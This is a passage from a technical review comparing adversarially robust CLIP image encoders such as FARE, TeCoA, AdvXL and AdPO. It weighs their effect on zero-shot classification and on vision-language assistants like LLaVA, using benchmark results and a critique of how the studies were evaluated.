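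Robust pretraining had other benefits too. POPE tests whether assistants describe things that aren't in a picture by asking them whether particular objects are present. The original CLIP's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.4, AdvXLCLIP-L's was 83.4 and FARE⁴'s was 77.1. Going from light to heavy artificial snow cut COCO captioning scores by 14% with the original CLIP, 23% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 50% with FARE⁴. Low contrast, however, cut scores by about 94% with both robust encoders, compared with 31% with the original.

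Pairing the original CLIP with a robust encoder does not give an assistant the strengths of both, because an attacker only has to corrupt the vectors from the weaker encoder. With CLIP and AdvXL-G together, LLaVA captioned clean COCO images almost as well as with CLIP alone, but under a single APGD attack at 4/255 it scored 18.1, compared with 93.2 with AdvXL-G alone.

### Whether FARE had an assistant of its own

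The comparison would be unfair if AdvXLCLIP-L had an assistant trained around it while FARE⁴ was used with one trained for the original CLIP. Malik and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They call FARE and Sim-CLIP plug-and-play baselines, yet they describe the main comparison as between encoders "under standard two-stage LLaVA training". Their appendix has a second set of results for which, according to the captions, they fully fine-tuned every assistant around its encoder, including the one with FARE⁴. Sim-CLIP⁴ has identical scores in both sets, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong for that encoder.

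Which description is right hardly affects the main conclusion. In the appendix, FARE⁴ averages 13.6 on captions and 13.2% on questions under the ensemble attack at 8/255, practically the same as in the main comparison. On COCO it scores 18.0, compared with 47.1 for AdvXL-G, whose assistant had the same kind of training. FARE⁴'s weakness under strong attacks therefore lies in the encoder, and training a connector and language model on its vectors does not fix it. This also means that training the assistant around the encoder, one half of the proposal, does not by itself provide robustness. That training is needed because an existing connector can't use the vectors that an encoder such as AdvXLCLIP-L produces.

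### Adversarial training inside the assistant

If the assistant has to be trained anyway, it could be trained on attacked images. For an image x, a prompt p and a correct answer with words y₁ to y_T, the loss is the usual one for language models,

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, p)

Malik and colleagues used three PGD steps within 4/255 to raise this loss, then updated the connector and the language model to lower it on the attacked image. By default, they did this only in LLaVA's second training stage and kept the image encoder frozen.

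With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the result was worse than with no adversarial training. The average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, while scores under the ensemble attack stayed practically at zero. This is probably because an attack can move the frozen encoder's vectors almost anywhere, so the vectors of an attacked image contain very little information about the picture. The language model can then lower its loss only by relying less on the image and guessing from the prompt, which hurts it on clean images as well.

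The same training helped somewhat when it started from AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, captioning rose from 41.6 to 43.5 CIDEr points and question answering from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, captioning fell by 4.0 points and question answering by 2.5 percentage points. The gain in question answering looks real, but the gain in captioning is doubtful because 1.9 points is not much more than noise. Changing the number of attack steps in training from three to one or five moved the same captioning score by 0.8 to 1.4 points in no consistent direction.

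Letting the encoder change during this stage lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Malik and colleagues conclude that training must preserve the encoder's robust representations. FARE's reasoning is similar, except that the encoder to preserve is the original CLIP rather than a robust one.

Because their encoder was frozen, the failure with ordinary CLIP doesn't show whether CLIP could have become robust inside the assistant if its weights had also been updated. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence that it could not. In the earlier *Double Visual Defense*, they also trained LLaVA on attacked images, using a recipe that updates the image encoder at one twentieth of the normal learning rate. When they started from ordinary CLIP, they got a "completely crashed model", for which they give no scores.

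Their own encoder, ΔCLIP, did not start from CLIP's weights. They trained it on DataComp-1B, a web dataset, with CLIP's contrastive loss and attacks that tried to match each image with the wrong text. Half the texts were original web captions and half were synthetic. To reduce compute, most training used small images and weak attacks.

| Stage | Image size | Attack steps | Radius | Images processed |
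|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

ΔCLIP's text encoder had its own pretraining on clean data and stayed frozen throughout, so ΔCLIP has no tie to OpenAI's embedding space, whereas AdvXL has an indirect one.

LLaVA trained normally with ΔCLIP scored 120.1 on COCO with clean images and 76.4 under attack at 8/255, compared with 106.8 and 30.4 for LLaVA with FARE⁴. Adversarial training of the assistant at 8/255 raised the score under attack to 81.3 but lowered the clean score to 108.6. As in the later study, question answering gained more, with VQAv2 accuracy at 8/255 rising from 41.1% to 52.4%. The comparison with FARE is less controlled than the one with AdvXLCLIP-L, because ΔCLIP is a ViT-H, about twice the size of FARE⁴'s ViT-L, and takes larger images. But the two studies,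 which used different encoders, both found that adversarial training of the assistant works only if the encoder is already robust.

*Double Visual Defense* suggests that its models could be drop-in replacements for CLIP and LLaVA in many cases. This is true when someone replaces all of LLaVA or both of CLIP's encoders, but not when they replace only the image encoder of an existing assistant.

### Training the encoder through a language model

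*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise. It changes only the image encoder, so existing assistants can use the result, but its training objective is based on what an assistant writes and does not penalise the encoder for moving away from CLIP's embeddings.

The method adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each ImageNet picture x, the same attack as in FARE's training produces an altered version z. The assistant then describes both. Its description of the clean picture, y_w, counts as the preferred answer, and its description of the attacked one, y_l, as the rejected answer, so the method needs no labels or human captions. The first part of the loss is

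L_PIO = −log σ( β · log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log [π(y_l | z) / π_ref(y_l | z)] )

where π gives the probability of an answer under the assistant in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the assistant as it was at the start, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the good description a thousand times more probable and the bad one a thousand times less. Such factors are realistic, because the probability of a description is the product of the probabilities of all its words. The expression in the outer brackets is then 0.1 × (6.9 + 6.9) = 1.38, and the loss falls to 0.22.

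This loss discourages wrong descriptions of attacked images without encouraging right ones, so Liu and colleagues add a second term that raises the probability of y_w given z. The term weights each word by the probability the assistant currently gives it, and this weight is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the weight cancels the division and the term raises p itself. A word with a probability of 0.01 then has a hundredth of the influence it would have under the ordinary loss, so very unlikely words have little effect on the encoder's training.

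The second term may be more important than this explanation suggests. Contrary to what Liu and colleagues argue, the preference loss can change the model even when the two descriptions are indistinguishable, because the two probabilities in their formula depend on different images. If an attack fails and the assistant describes z correctly, y_l is a correct description, but the loss still makes it less probable for the attacked image. The second term counteracts this. In their ablation, increasing its weight, up to about that of the first term, clearly improved robustness and hardly affected clean performance.

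To save computation, AdPO trains the encoder inside a small assistant with a 450-million-parameter language model, then moves it to LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has a language model the encoder was not trained with. Training ran for two epochs on ImageNet with a perturbation radius of 2/255. On clean COCO images, LLaVA scored 115.3 with the AdPO encoder, 115.5 with the original CLIP and 109.9 with FARE. Under attacks of radius 4/255, it scored 47.6 on COCO with AdPO and 31.0 with FARE, and its VQAv2 accuracy was 37.6% with AdPO and 23.0% with FARE.

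Malik and colleagues were less impressed with AdPO. In their comparison on COCO and VQAv2, it did better than FARE⁴ on both clean and attacked images, but they describe the two as similarly limited under the ensemble attack at 4/255 and 8/255. The larger radius is four times the one Liu and colleagues trained with, so a weak result there is expected. The two papers are harder to reconcile at 4/255, because the lead of 16.6 CIDEr points that Liu and colleagues report is not small.

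### Does compatibility set a ceiling?

Malik and colleagues attribute FARE⁴'s low scores to a "hard ceiling imposed by CLIP-space compatibility constraints". Their experiments show that FARE⁴ is much less robust than AdvXLCLIP-L, but not why, because the two encoders also differ in how much adversarial training they had. FARE⁴ was trained for two epochs on ImageNet, or about 2.6 million attacked images. *Double Visual Defense* used 5.76 billion for ΔCLIP, about 2,250 times as many. Its attacks had fewer steps, but the training still needed about 640 times as many gradient computations, and AdvXL's pretraining was on a similar scale. The web-scale encoders also learned from text, while FARE learns from images alone, and any of these differences could account for the gap.

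In the table, the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet was less robust than FARE⁴ on both tasks, even though it never had to match CLIP's embeddings and had an assistant trained around it. Dropping compatibility with CLIP without adding data therefore brought no advantage here. The evidence is weak, since this encoder is less than a third of FARE⁴'s size and lacked CLIP's original training. Malik and colleagues also conclude from it that scale without text is insufficient, but it cannot support that conclusion because it had neither scale nor text.

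AdPO's results, if they hold up, also show that an encoder can be much more robust than FARE's and still be compatible with the original. AdPO starts from the same weights as FARE, trains on the same pictures for the same number of epochs, and produces an encoder that works in an unmodified LLaVA.

There is a theoretical argument that matching the original embeddings limits robustness, though it does not establish a general ceiling. Two photographs might differ by at most 10/255 in any pixel, for example because a faint sign is legible in one and blank in the other. The image halfway between them is within 5/255 of both, so an attacker with a radius of 8/255 can reach it from either. FARE trains the encoder to give that one image the original embeddings of both photographs. If those embeddings are a distance d apart, the encoder's output must be at least d/2 from one of them. An encoder with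 no fixed target could give both photographs the same embedding and be perfectly stable, but it could then never read the sign.

Staying compatible with the original encoder reduces robustness where CLIP's embeddings depend on very faint details. But most photographs of different things differ by far more than 16/255 in many pixels, so for them an encoder could in principle keep the original embeddings and resist every permitted attack. Whether training can find such an encoder has to be tested. AdvXLCLIP-L's clean scores are close to the original CLIP's, which suggests that robustness at 8/255 requires giving up little that matters to an assistant.

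The decisive experiment would be to train FARE on as much data as its rivals. This is possible because its loss needs neither labels nor text. The CC3M runs that compared FARE with caption-based methods were a small step in this direction, but CC3M has only about three million images. If a FARE encoder trained on billions of images stayed near 13 CIDEr under the ensemble attack, that would be strong evidence that compatibility with the original encoder limits robustness. If it approached 40, the advantage of AdvXLCLIP-L would come from its data. On current evidence, scale more likely explains most of the gap, and compatibility may explain some of it.

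### What compatibility saves

A supporter of FARE can accept all these scores and still argue that it is meant to repair existing assistants with little compute and without retraining them. ΔCLIP took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Adopting it also means retraining the assistant's connector and language model, which is impossible without the assistant's training data. AdPO keeps most of FARE's convenience, though its training has to run a language model as well as the encoder.

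Compatible encoders also do well against one common kind of attack, in which the attacker prepares images on ordinary CLIP without knowing that the developer has replaced the encoder. Malik and colleagues made adversarial images at 8/255 against a LLaVA with the original CLIP and showed them to assistants with other encoders. The COCO score was 114.1 with FARE⁴ and 109.8 with AdvXL-G, both close to their clean scores, so the attack achieved almost nothing. The web-scale encoders have an advantage when the attacker works on the robust model itself, which is easy if its weights are public.

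Avoiding retraining is a weaker reason to stay compatible when the assistant is new. A developer who is going to train a connector and a language model anyway needs little extra compute to train them with a robust encoder, and doesn't have to pretrain the encoder because the AdvXL weights are public. In *Double Visual Defense*, even the adversarial version of LLaVA's second training stage took only about a day and a half on 32 mid-range GPUs.

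## Which approach transfers better to unseen classification tasks

Zero-shot classification is the most direct test of an image encoder because it involves no connector or language model that could affect the result. TeCoA should be strong on ImageNet and weaker elsewhere because it is trained on ImageNet's 1,000 class names. FARE stays close to the original embedding, which should help it wherever CLIP does well.

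Schlarmann and colleagues compared supervised and unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning of ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They trained all four robust encoders on the same ImageNet images. They computed clean scores on every test image and robust scores on 1,000 images per dataset, which they attacked with two versions of APGD at 100 steps each.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other 13, clean | Other 13, 2/255 | Other 13, 4/255 |
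|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA wins on ImageNet by a wide margin, and TeCoA² even beats the original CLIP there by 5.3 points on clean images. But TeCoA was trained on ImageNet's labels, so these results are weak evidence about transfer. On the other 13 datasets, which method does better depends on what the comparison holds equal.

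### Equal radius or equal clean accuracy

When both are trained at the same radius, FARE is clearly better than TeCoA on clean images, but its robustness can be better or worse. With both trained at 2/255, FARE's average accuracy is 7.0 points higher on clean images, about the same under attack at 2/255, and 6.5 points lower under attack at 4/255. With both trained at 4/255, its average is 6.9 points higher on clean images, 3.6 points higher under attack at 2/255, and 0.5 points higher under attack at 4/255.

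However, TeCoA² lost 13.1 points of CLIP's clean accuracy on these datasets and FARE² only 6.1, although both were trained at the same radius, so TeCoA²'s greater robustness is to be expected. Comparing robustness at a similar loss of clean accuracy is more useful for choosing an encoder. The closest pair is FARE⁴ and TeCoA², with clean averages of 61.1% and 60.0%. FARE⁴'s robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher at 2/255 and 5.4 points higher at 4/255.

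On the 13 unseen datasets, FARE⁴ is more accurate than both TeCoA encoders on clean images and at both attack radii, so neither TeCoA encoder is worth choosing for a user who cares only about these datasets. FARE² is a reasonable choice for someone who values clean accuracy most and expects only weak attacks.

This is a good argument for FARE, though it relies on two encoders per method that happened to have similar clean accuracy. Schlarmann and colleagues also chose the learning rate by testing FARE, and only afterwards checked that it suited TeCoA. TeCoA might have done better on unseen datasets with settings chosen for that purpose.

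### How one dataset tips the averages

Part of FARE's lead comes from PCAM, a dataset of tissue images that the model classifies by whether they contain a tumour. The two classes are the same size, so guessing gives 50%. The original CLIP scores 52.0% and all four robust encoders score between 49.9% and 50.0%, which means none of them can do the task.

Their robust scores on PCAM at 4/255 nevertheless range from 50.2% for FARE⁴ and 44.0% for TeCoA⁴ down to 17.2% for FARE² and 16.0% for TeCoA². FARE⁴ almost certainly gives nearly every image the same answer. An attacker can't change that answer, so the encoder keeps its 50% accuracy and looks robust. TeCoA² varies its answers but is no more accurate than guessing, and an attacker can turn most of its correct answers into errors.

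Without PCAM, the robust averages at 4/255 are 27.9% for TeCoA², 20.7% for FARE², 30.9% for TeCoA⁴ and 31.0% for FARE⁴. FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA⁴ shrinks from half a point to 0.1 points. Even the original lead was too small to mean much, since an average over 13 datasets of 1,000 images each has a standard error of about 0.4 points. FARE⁴'s lead over TeCoA², which has similar clean accuracy, shrinks from 5.4 to 3.1 points but is still well above sampling error.

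Two other datasets favour TeCoA. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain paintings, drawings and other renderings of ImageNet's classes, so only the pictures are new to the encoders. At 4/255, TeCoA⁴ beats FARE⁴ by 1.3 points on ImageNet-R and 3.3 on ImageNet-Sketch. FARE's advantage is largest where the classes are finer than ImageNet's. On Stanford Cars, FARE⁴ classifies 63.8% of clean pictures correctly and TeCoA⁴ 37.9%, and on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers the scores are 58.1% and 38.4%. Without PCAM and the two ImageNet variants, FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by half a point at 4/255, which is still effectively a tie.

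*Quality Text, Robust Vision* independently confirms that FARE has a large lead over TeCoA on clean images and that the two tie in robustness. It tested the public ViT-L/14 weights of both methods on 12 datasets with its own evaluation code, and ran the attacks at full numerical precision, which makes them stronger. FARE averaged 54.5% on clean images and TeCoA 46.2%. Under attack at 4/255, they scored 25.5% and 24.9%.

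In the same test, QT-AFT, the paper's caption-based method, had a robust average of 24.7% on this model, slightly lower than FARE's. The gap came from PCAM, where QT-AFT scored 28.4% and FARE 48.0%. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.3% and FARE 23.5%.

### Smaller encoders and a better TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues also compared the methods on ViT-B/32 at a training radius of 1/255, the setting used in the first TeCoA experiments. They included the original TeCoA checkpoint and a version they retrained with their own recipe.

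| ViT-B/32 encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 1/255 | Other 13, clean | Other 13, 1/255 | Other 13, 2/255 | Other 13, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, original checkpoint | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% | 27.1% | 9.8% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 9.6% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% | 20.1% | 2.9% |

The new recipe improved TeCoA by more than 15 points on ImageNet, both with and without attacks. On the other datasets, it raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and did not improve robustness. The new recipe thus mainly helped TeCoA with the classes it was trained on, as we would expect if the overfitting objection is right. The old checkpoint is therefore a much fairer baseline on unseen tasks than on ImageNet.

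FARE matches the retrained TeCoA's accuracy under attack at radius 1/255, and its clean accuracy is 7.4 points higher. At larger radii, FARE's accuracy falls faster than TeCoA's. The pattern is the same for the ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 2/255, where FARE and TeCoA tie at 2/255 and TeCoA leads by 6.5 points at 4/255.

At equal clean accuracy, the comparison would again change, and FARE would probably be more robust than TeCoA. The FARE⁴ version of ViT-B/32 has 48.6% clean accuracy, with robust accuracy of 33.7% at 2/255 and 21.9% at 4/255. Linear interpolation between that encoder and the FARE encoder in the table gives about 29% at 2/255 and 15% at 4/255 for TeCoA's clean accuracy of 53.1%, compared with TeCoA's 26.6% and 9.6%. Real encoders may not lie on this line, but the estimate suggests that FARE is weaker beyond its training radius mostly because it keeps more clean accuracy.

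### Opposite results for TGA-ZSR

Other papers rank the methods very differently. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) report the largest advantage over FARE in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. Their supervised method, TGA-ZSR, preserves attention maps, and its robust average over 16 datasets is 23.84 points higher than FARE's. But in the main comparison of *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, TGA-ZSR comes last, more than 12 points behind FARE.

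The two papers' experimental setups have little in common. Yu and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet with two attack steps at 1/255, and tested with 100 steps of PGD at the same radius. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* trained ViT-B/16 on all of ImageNet and tested at 4/255 with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack.

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD at 1/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
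|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 45.8% | 28.1% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 43.1% | 23.6% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% | 51.1% | 10.3% |
| FARE | 59.9% | 18.3% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT | – | – | 51.6% | 25.8% |

(The column names give the training data. The scores are averages over 16 datasets, which for the first two columns include Tiny-ImageNet itself.)

The choice of attack explains much of the disagreement. When Yu and colleagues used AutoAttack at 1/255, with the same training data, TGA-ZSR's robust average fell to 30.9%. Its lead over FARE shrank from 23.8 to 11.1 points, and its lead over PMG-AFT shrank from 9.6 points to less than 0.1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

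For the AutoAttack test, Yu and colleagues used a different encoder, with the weight of one loss term lowered from 0.05 to 0.009. That term keeps the attention maps of clean images close to the original CLIP's. In their ablation, adding it at full weight raised robust accuracy under PGD from 31.7% to 42.0%. This gain is suspicious because the term never uses attacked images, and because the gain is absent when the encoder with the lower weight is tested with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Most likely the term made the encoder harder to attack with PGD without making it much more robust. Small changes in the loss weights also moved robust accuracy on the validation set between 46% and 64%, which is another sign that the PGD scores are unreliable.

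Training data matters too. When Yu and colleagues repeated their PGD test after training on 100 ImageNet classes, TGA-ZSR beat PMG-AFT by only 0.8 points, though it still beat FARE by 13.3. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* trained TGA-ZSR on all of ImageNet with the published settings, which were tuned on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. Its comparison at 4/255 therefore puts TGA-ZSR at a disadvantage and doesn't refute the results at 1/255.

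The paper's scores for TGA-ZSR are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, TGA-ZSR classifies 15.1% of clean pictures correctly on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, but it scores about 79% in the paper's other tests. The low ranking doesn't depend on this, because TGA-ZSR also came last under 10-step PGD and two other kinds of attack. One of these was the CW attack, which targets the gap between the scores of the right class and the best wrong one. TGA-ZSR's accuracy was 0.2% under CW, compared with 15.8% under PGD. Yu and colleagues had measured 40.5% under CW at a radius of 1/255, but the AdvFLYP experiments found a similar collapse under AutoAttack at that radius, so a large radius alone can't explain the collapse.

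TGA-ZSR is weak evidence that fine-tuning with labels transfers better than fine-tuning with image embeddings. Its clean accuracy is good for a supervised method, but its robustness varies too much with the attack and the training set-up to support a general conclusion.

### Why FARE does badly after small-scale training

A more serious challenge to FARE in Yu and colleagues' results is that plain TeCoA, which shows no sign of gradient masking, beat it by 9.8 points under PGD and 6.8 under AutoAttack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, also trained both methods on Tiny-ImageNet and found the same order under attack. At 1/255, TeCoA averaged 26.5% under attack and FARE 20.0%, while FARE led on clean images by 51.0% to 40.3%. With training and testing at 4/255, TeCoA scored 10.0% under attack and FARE 3.7%, while FARE led by 10.6 points on clean images.

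These results conflict with the tie that Schlarmann and colleagues found on the same model, ViT-B/32, at the same radius of 1/255. The obvious difference is in training, where they used 1.28 million full-size images and ten attack steps, while the Tiny-ImageNet experiments used 100,000 small images and two steps. The two methods also tied in the TRAG paper when both were retrained on ImageNet at 1/255.

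FARE probably needs more training, or a stronger training attack, to become robust. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, FARE lost only 4.6 points of CLIP's clean accuracy, compared with 18.6 for TeCoA, so it was still close to the original encoder, which has no robustness. A developer with little data and compute may still get more robustness from TeCoA. But these experiments include no FARE encoder that lost as much clean accuracy as TeCoA did, so they don't compare the methods at equal clean accuracy.

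PCAM also distorts this comparison. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, it skews the average in TeCoA's favor. TeCoA scored 47.4% on it under PGD and FARE 10.2%, which accounts for 2.3 points of TeCoA's 9.8-point lead. In the main comparison of *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, PCAM skews the average in FARE's favor. FARE scored 48.0% on it with and without attacks, while TeCoA fell to 20.5% under attack. FARE's robust average is 0.6 points higher in the full table, but on the other 15 datasets TeCoA averaged 21.8% and FARE 20.7%. FARE still had 7 points more clean accuracy.

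### Sensitivity to pixels

Xing and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference in robustness. They added random noise n to clean images and measured how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

τ = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Xing and colleagues measured τ, the distance noise moves an image's embedding divided by the embedding's original length. If noise moves an embedding from (3, 4) to (3, 4.5), τ is 0.5/5, or 0.1. On images from 16 datasets, they found that adversarial fine-tuning reduces τ by orders of magnitude, though FARE remained more sensitive to noise than TeCoA and PMG-AFT. The researchers think this explains FARE's lower robustness, since an encoder that hardly reacts to pixel changes is difficult to attack, but they add that such an encoder is also less expressive.

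The explanation is plausible and fits FARE's loss. The original CLIP reacts strongly to small differences between images, and an encoder trained to reproduce its embeddings must keep some of that sensitivity. TeCoA can drop any detail that doesn't help tell its 1,000 classes apart. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a τ of zero but could not classify anything. FARE⁴'s constant answer on PCAM is a small example of robustness that comes from ignoring differences between images.

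But random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because its effects mostly cancel out. The measurement also used the encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet, and the FARE encoder was probably undertrained. It therefore can't show whether FARE's loss preserves sensitivity or the training was too short to remove it.

A second experiment gives some evidence that FARE's encoder retains more usable information. Xing and colleagues propose a defence that the user applies to each incoming image, changing its pixels by up to 4/255 to move its embedding as far as possible from the original. This often pushes an attacked image out of the small region where CLIP misclassifies it. With this defence, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE but only from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points for FARE and 0.4 for TeCoA. Xing and colleagues attribute FARE's larger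 gain to the sensitivity it has kept.

With the added defence, FARE was ahead on both measures. But the attacker in this test did not know about the defence, and Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who did could include it in the attack. The result is therefore better evidence of what FARE's encoder can still distinguish than of how safe it is.

### Losses common to all methods

On some datasets, the choice of method hardly matters because every robust encoder does badly. In EuroSAT, the task is to classify satellite images into ten types of land use, such as forest, river or motorway. In the ViT-L/14 comparison, the original CLIP classified 62.6% of the clean images correctly, compared with 26.1% for TeCoA², 25.4% for FARE², 22.5% for TeCoA⁴ and 18.3% for FARE⁴. Under attack at 4/255, the best robust encoder scored 11.1%, about as good as guessing. Captions did not help, as QT-AFT's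 clean accuracy on EuroSAT was 19.2%, between TeCoA's 17.0% and FARE's 21.9%.

More than half of the drop in EuroSAT accuracy under FARE and TeCoA also occurs without adversarial training, so adversarial training is not the main cause. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 42.6% to 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean Tiny-ImageNet images, to 21.9% after FARE and to 16.6% after TeCoA. An encoder fine-tuned only on photographs of objects seems to become worse at classifying images taken from above, whatever the loss function.

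FARE is easier than TeCoA to extend to new kinds of images because its loss doesn't need labels. A developer could add unlabelled satellite or tissue images to FARE's training set, while TeCoA would need labels for them. Schlarmann and colleagues trained only on ImageNet, so their results don't reflect this possible advantage.

### Natural variation

Accuracy under attack also says little about how an encoder copes with difficult images that nobody has altered pixel by pixel. In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared 22 vision-language models on such images, including four FARE encoders and two TeCoA encoders. Besides ordinary ImageNet pictures, their classification tests used:

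- **ImageNet-A**, 7,500 unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but that a standard image classifier gets wrong
- **typographic attacks**, pictures with a misleading word in them, either on a real label stuck to the object (the RTA-100 dataset) or added digitally
- **language-induced adversarial images**, pictures of animals from an image generator, whose prompts a search algorithm had optimised to cause errors (for example by putting clothes on dogs on a foggy day)

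The robust encoders did about as well as ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but mostly worse on the difficult images, averaging 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both below CLIP. Jia and colleagues conclude that training against artificial perturbations doesn't carry over to natural variation and can make a model more vulnerable to it.

The ImageNet-A result is the most damaging because its classes all come from ImageNet, so the robust encoders did worse than the original even on classes they had trained on. The result for misleading words is less surprising. A word on a sticker changes many pixels by far more than 4/255, so adversarial fine-tuning does not prepare an encoder for it. FARE even trains the new encoder to reproduce CLIP's embedding of any text in the picture, including CLIP's tendency to classify by the text rather than the object.

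The audit reports one average for all six robust encoders, so it doesn't show whether FARE or TeCoA does worse. The models in each family may also differ in size, which could account for some of the gap to CLIP. Yu and colleagues compare the two methods on ImageNet-A, using ViT-B/32 encoders trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The original CLIP scored 29.5%, FARE 16.2% and TeCoA 6.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images gave 17.2%, so FARE lost only slightly more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning did, while TeCoA lost much more. On ImageNet-R, the original scored 63.6%, FARE 58.6% and TeCoA 40.7%.

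On unattacked images, whether ordinary or difficult, FARE performs better than TeCoA in all of these experiments except those on ImageNet's own photographs and some datasets where every method fails. After full-scale training at the same radius, the two methods are about equally robust to attacks within that radius, but TeCoA is more robust to attacks beyond it. TeCoA is also more robust after small-scale training.

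### The comparison that would settle it

No published experiment varies training strength enough to compare the methods properly. A decisive experiment would train TeCoA and FARE on the same images at, say, five perturbation radii from 1/255 to 8/255, tuning the learning rate separately for each method and repeating each setting several times. Plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy would give one curve per method. At any given clean accuracy, the method with the higher curve would be better.

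The test datasets should contain only classes missing from the training labels and cover only tasks that the original CLIP can do. That would exclude PCAM, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The attack should be the complete AutoAttack, including its gradient-free part, so that a method can't appear robust by hiding its gradients. Ideally, a group that invented neither method would run the comparison.

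The closest existing test is the TRAG paper's CC3M comparison, in which FARE beat TeCoA with and without attacks. But it used only one training set-up for each method, and TeCoA had no class labels to learn from. Results from the four ViT-L/14 encoders also suggest that FARE would be more robust than TeCoA at a clean accuracy of around 60% on unseen datasets. TeCoA⁴ falls below about 55%, where there is no FARE encoder of that size to compare it with, so users who would give up almost any amount of clean accuracy for robustness can't yet know which method to choose.

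## What happens when a robust encoder replaces the original in an assistant

A robust encoder in an assistant, unlike one used for classification, has to work with components trained on the original encoder's vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE for this case and ran the main test of it. They replaced the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo with TeCoA², FARE², TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴ and left all other weights unchanged.

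The assistants captioned photographs from COCO and Flickr30k and answered questions from the general dataset VQAv2 and from TextVQA. Clean scores cover all available samples, and scores under attack cover 500 random images per dataset. The attacker had full access to the assistant, including the new encoder, and used the APGD ensemble. For captions, the attacker ran 100 steps against each of a photograph's five human captions and stopped attacking an image once the assistant's caption scored below a threshold (10 CIDEr points on COCO). For questions, the attacker used the five most common human answers and then tried to force the replies "Maybe" and "Word".

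### Captions and answers

The table gives LLaVA's averages over all four datasets, then separately for the two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and the two question-answering datasets (accuracy).

| Encoder in LLaVA | All four, clean | All four, 4/255 | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 96.5 | 2.1 | 55.8% | 0.0% |
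| TeCoA² | 61.6 | 19.0 | 77.8 | 22.8 | 45.5% | 15.3% |
| FARE² | 71.1 | 20.1 | 90.5 | 24.3 | 51.8% | 16.1% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 55.2 | 24.0 | 68.5 | 27.4 | 42.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE⁴ | 65.0 | 26.3 | 82.0 | 31.9 | 48.0% | 20.7% |

Schlarmann and colleagues summarize their results with the four-dataset averages, but these mix two metrics with no common unit. CIDEr scores differ more between encoders, so captioning dominates the average. At 4/255, FARE⁴ leads TeCoA⁴ by 2.3 points in the combined average, but by about 4.5 CIDEr points on captioning and only 0.2 percentage points on question answering. On VQAv2, TeCoA⁴ is slightly ahead, 31.7% to 30.5%.

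On clean images, FARE has a large advantage on both tasks. This is expected, since TeCoA's training lets embeddings move away from those the connector was trained on. FARE⁴ also captions attacked images better than TeCoA⁴ because it starts from a higher clean score. Both keep about two fifths of their clean captioning score at 4/255. On questions, TeCoA⁴ keeps 49% of its clean accuracy and FARE⁴ keeps 43%. FARE's advantage in the plug-in test therefore comes mostly from compatibility, and the test provides little evidence that its vectors are harder to disturb. This distinction doesn't matter to someone choosing an encoder for an existing assistant, because the user sees only the final answers.

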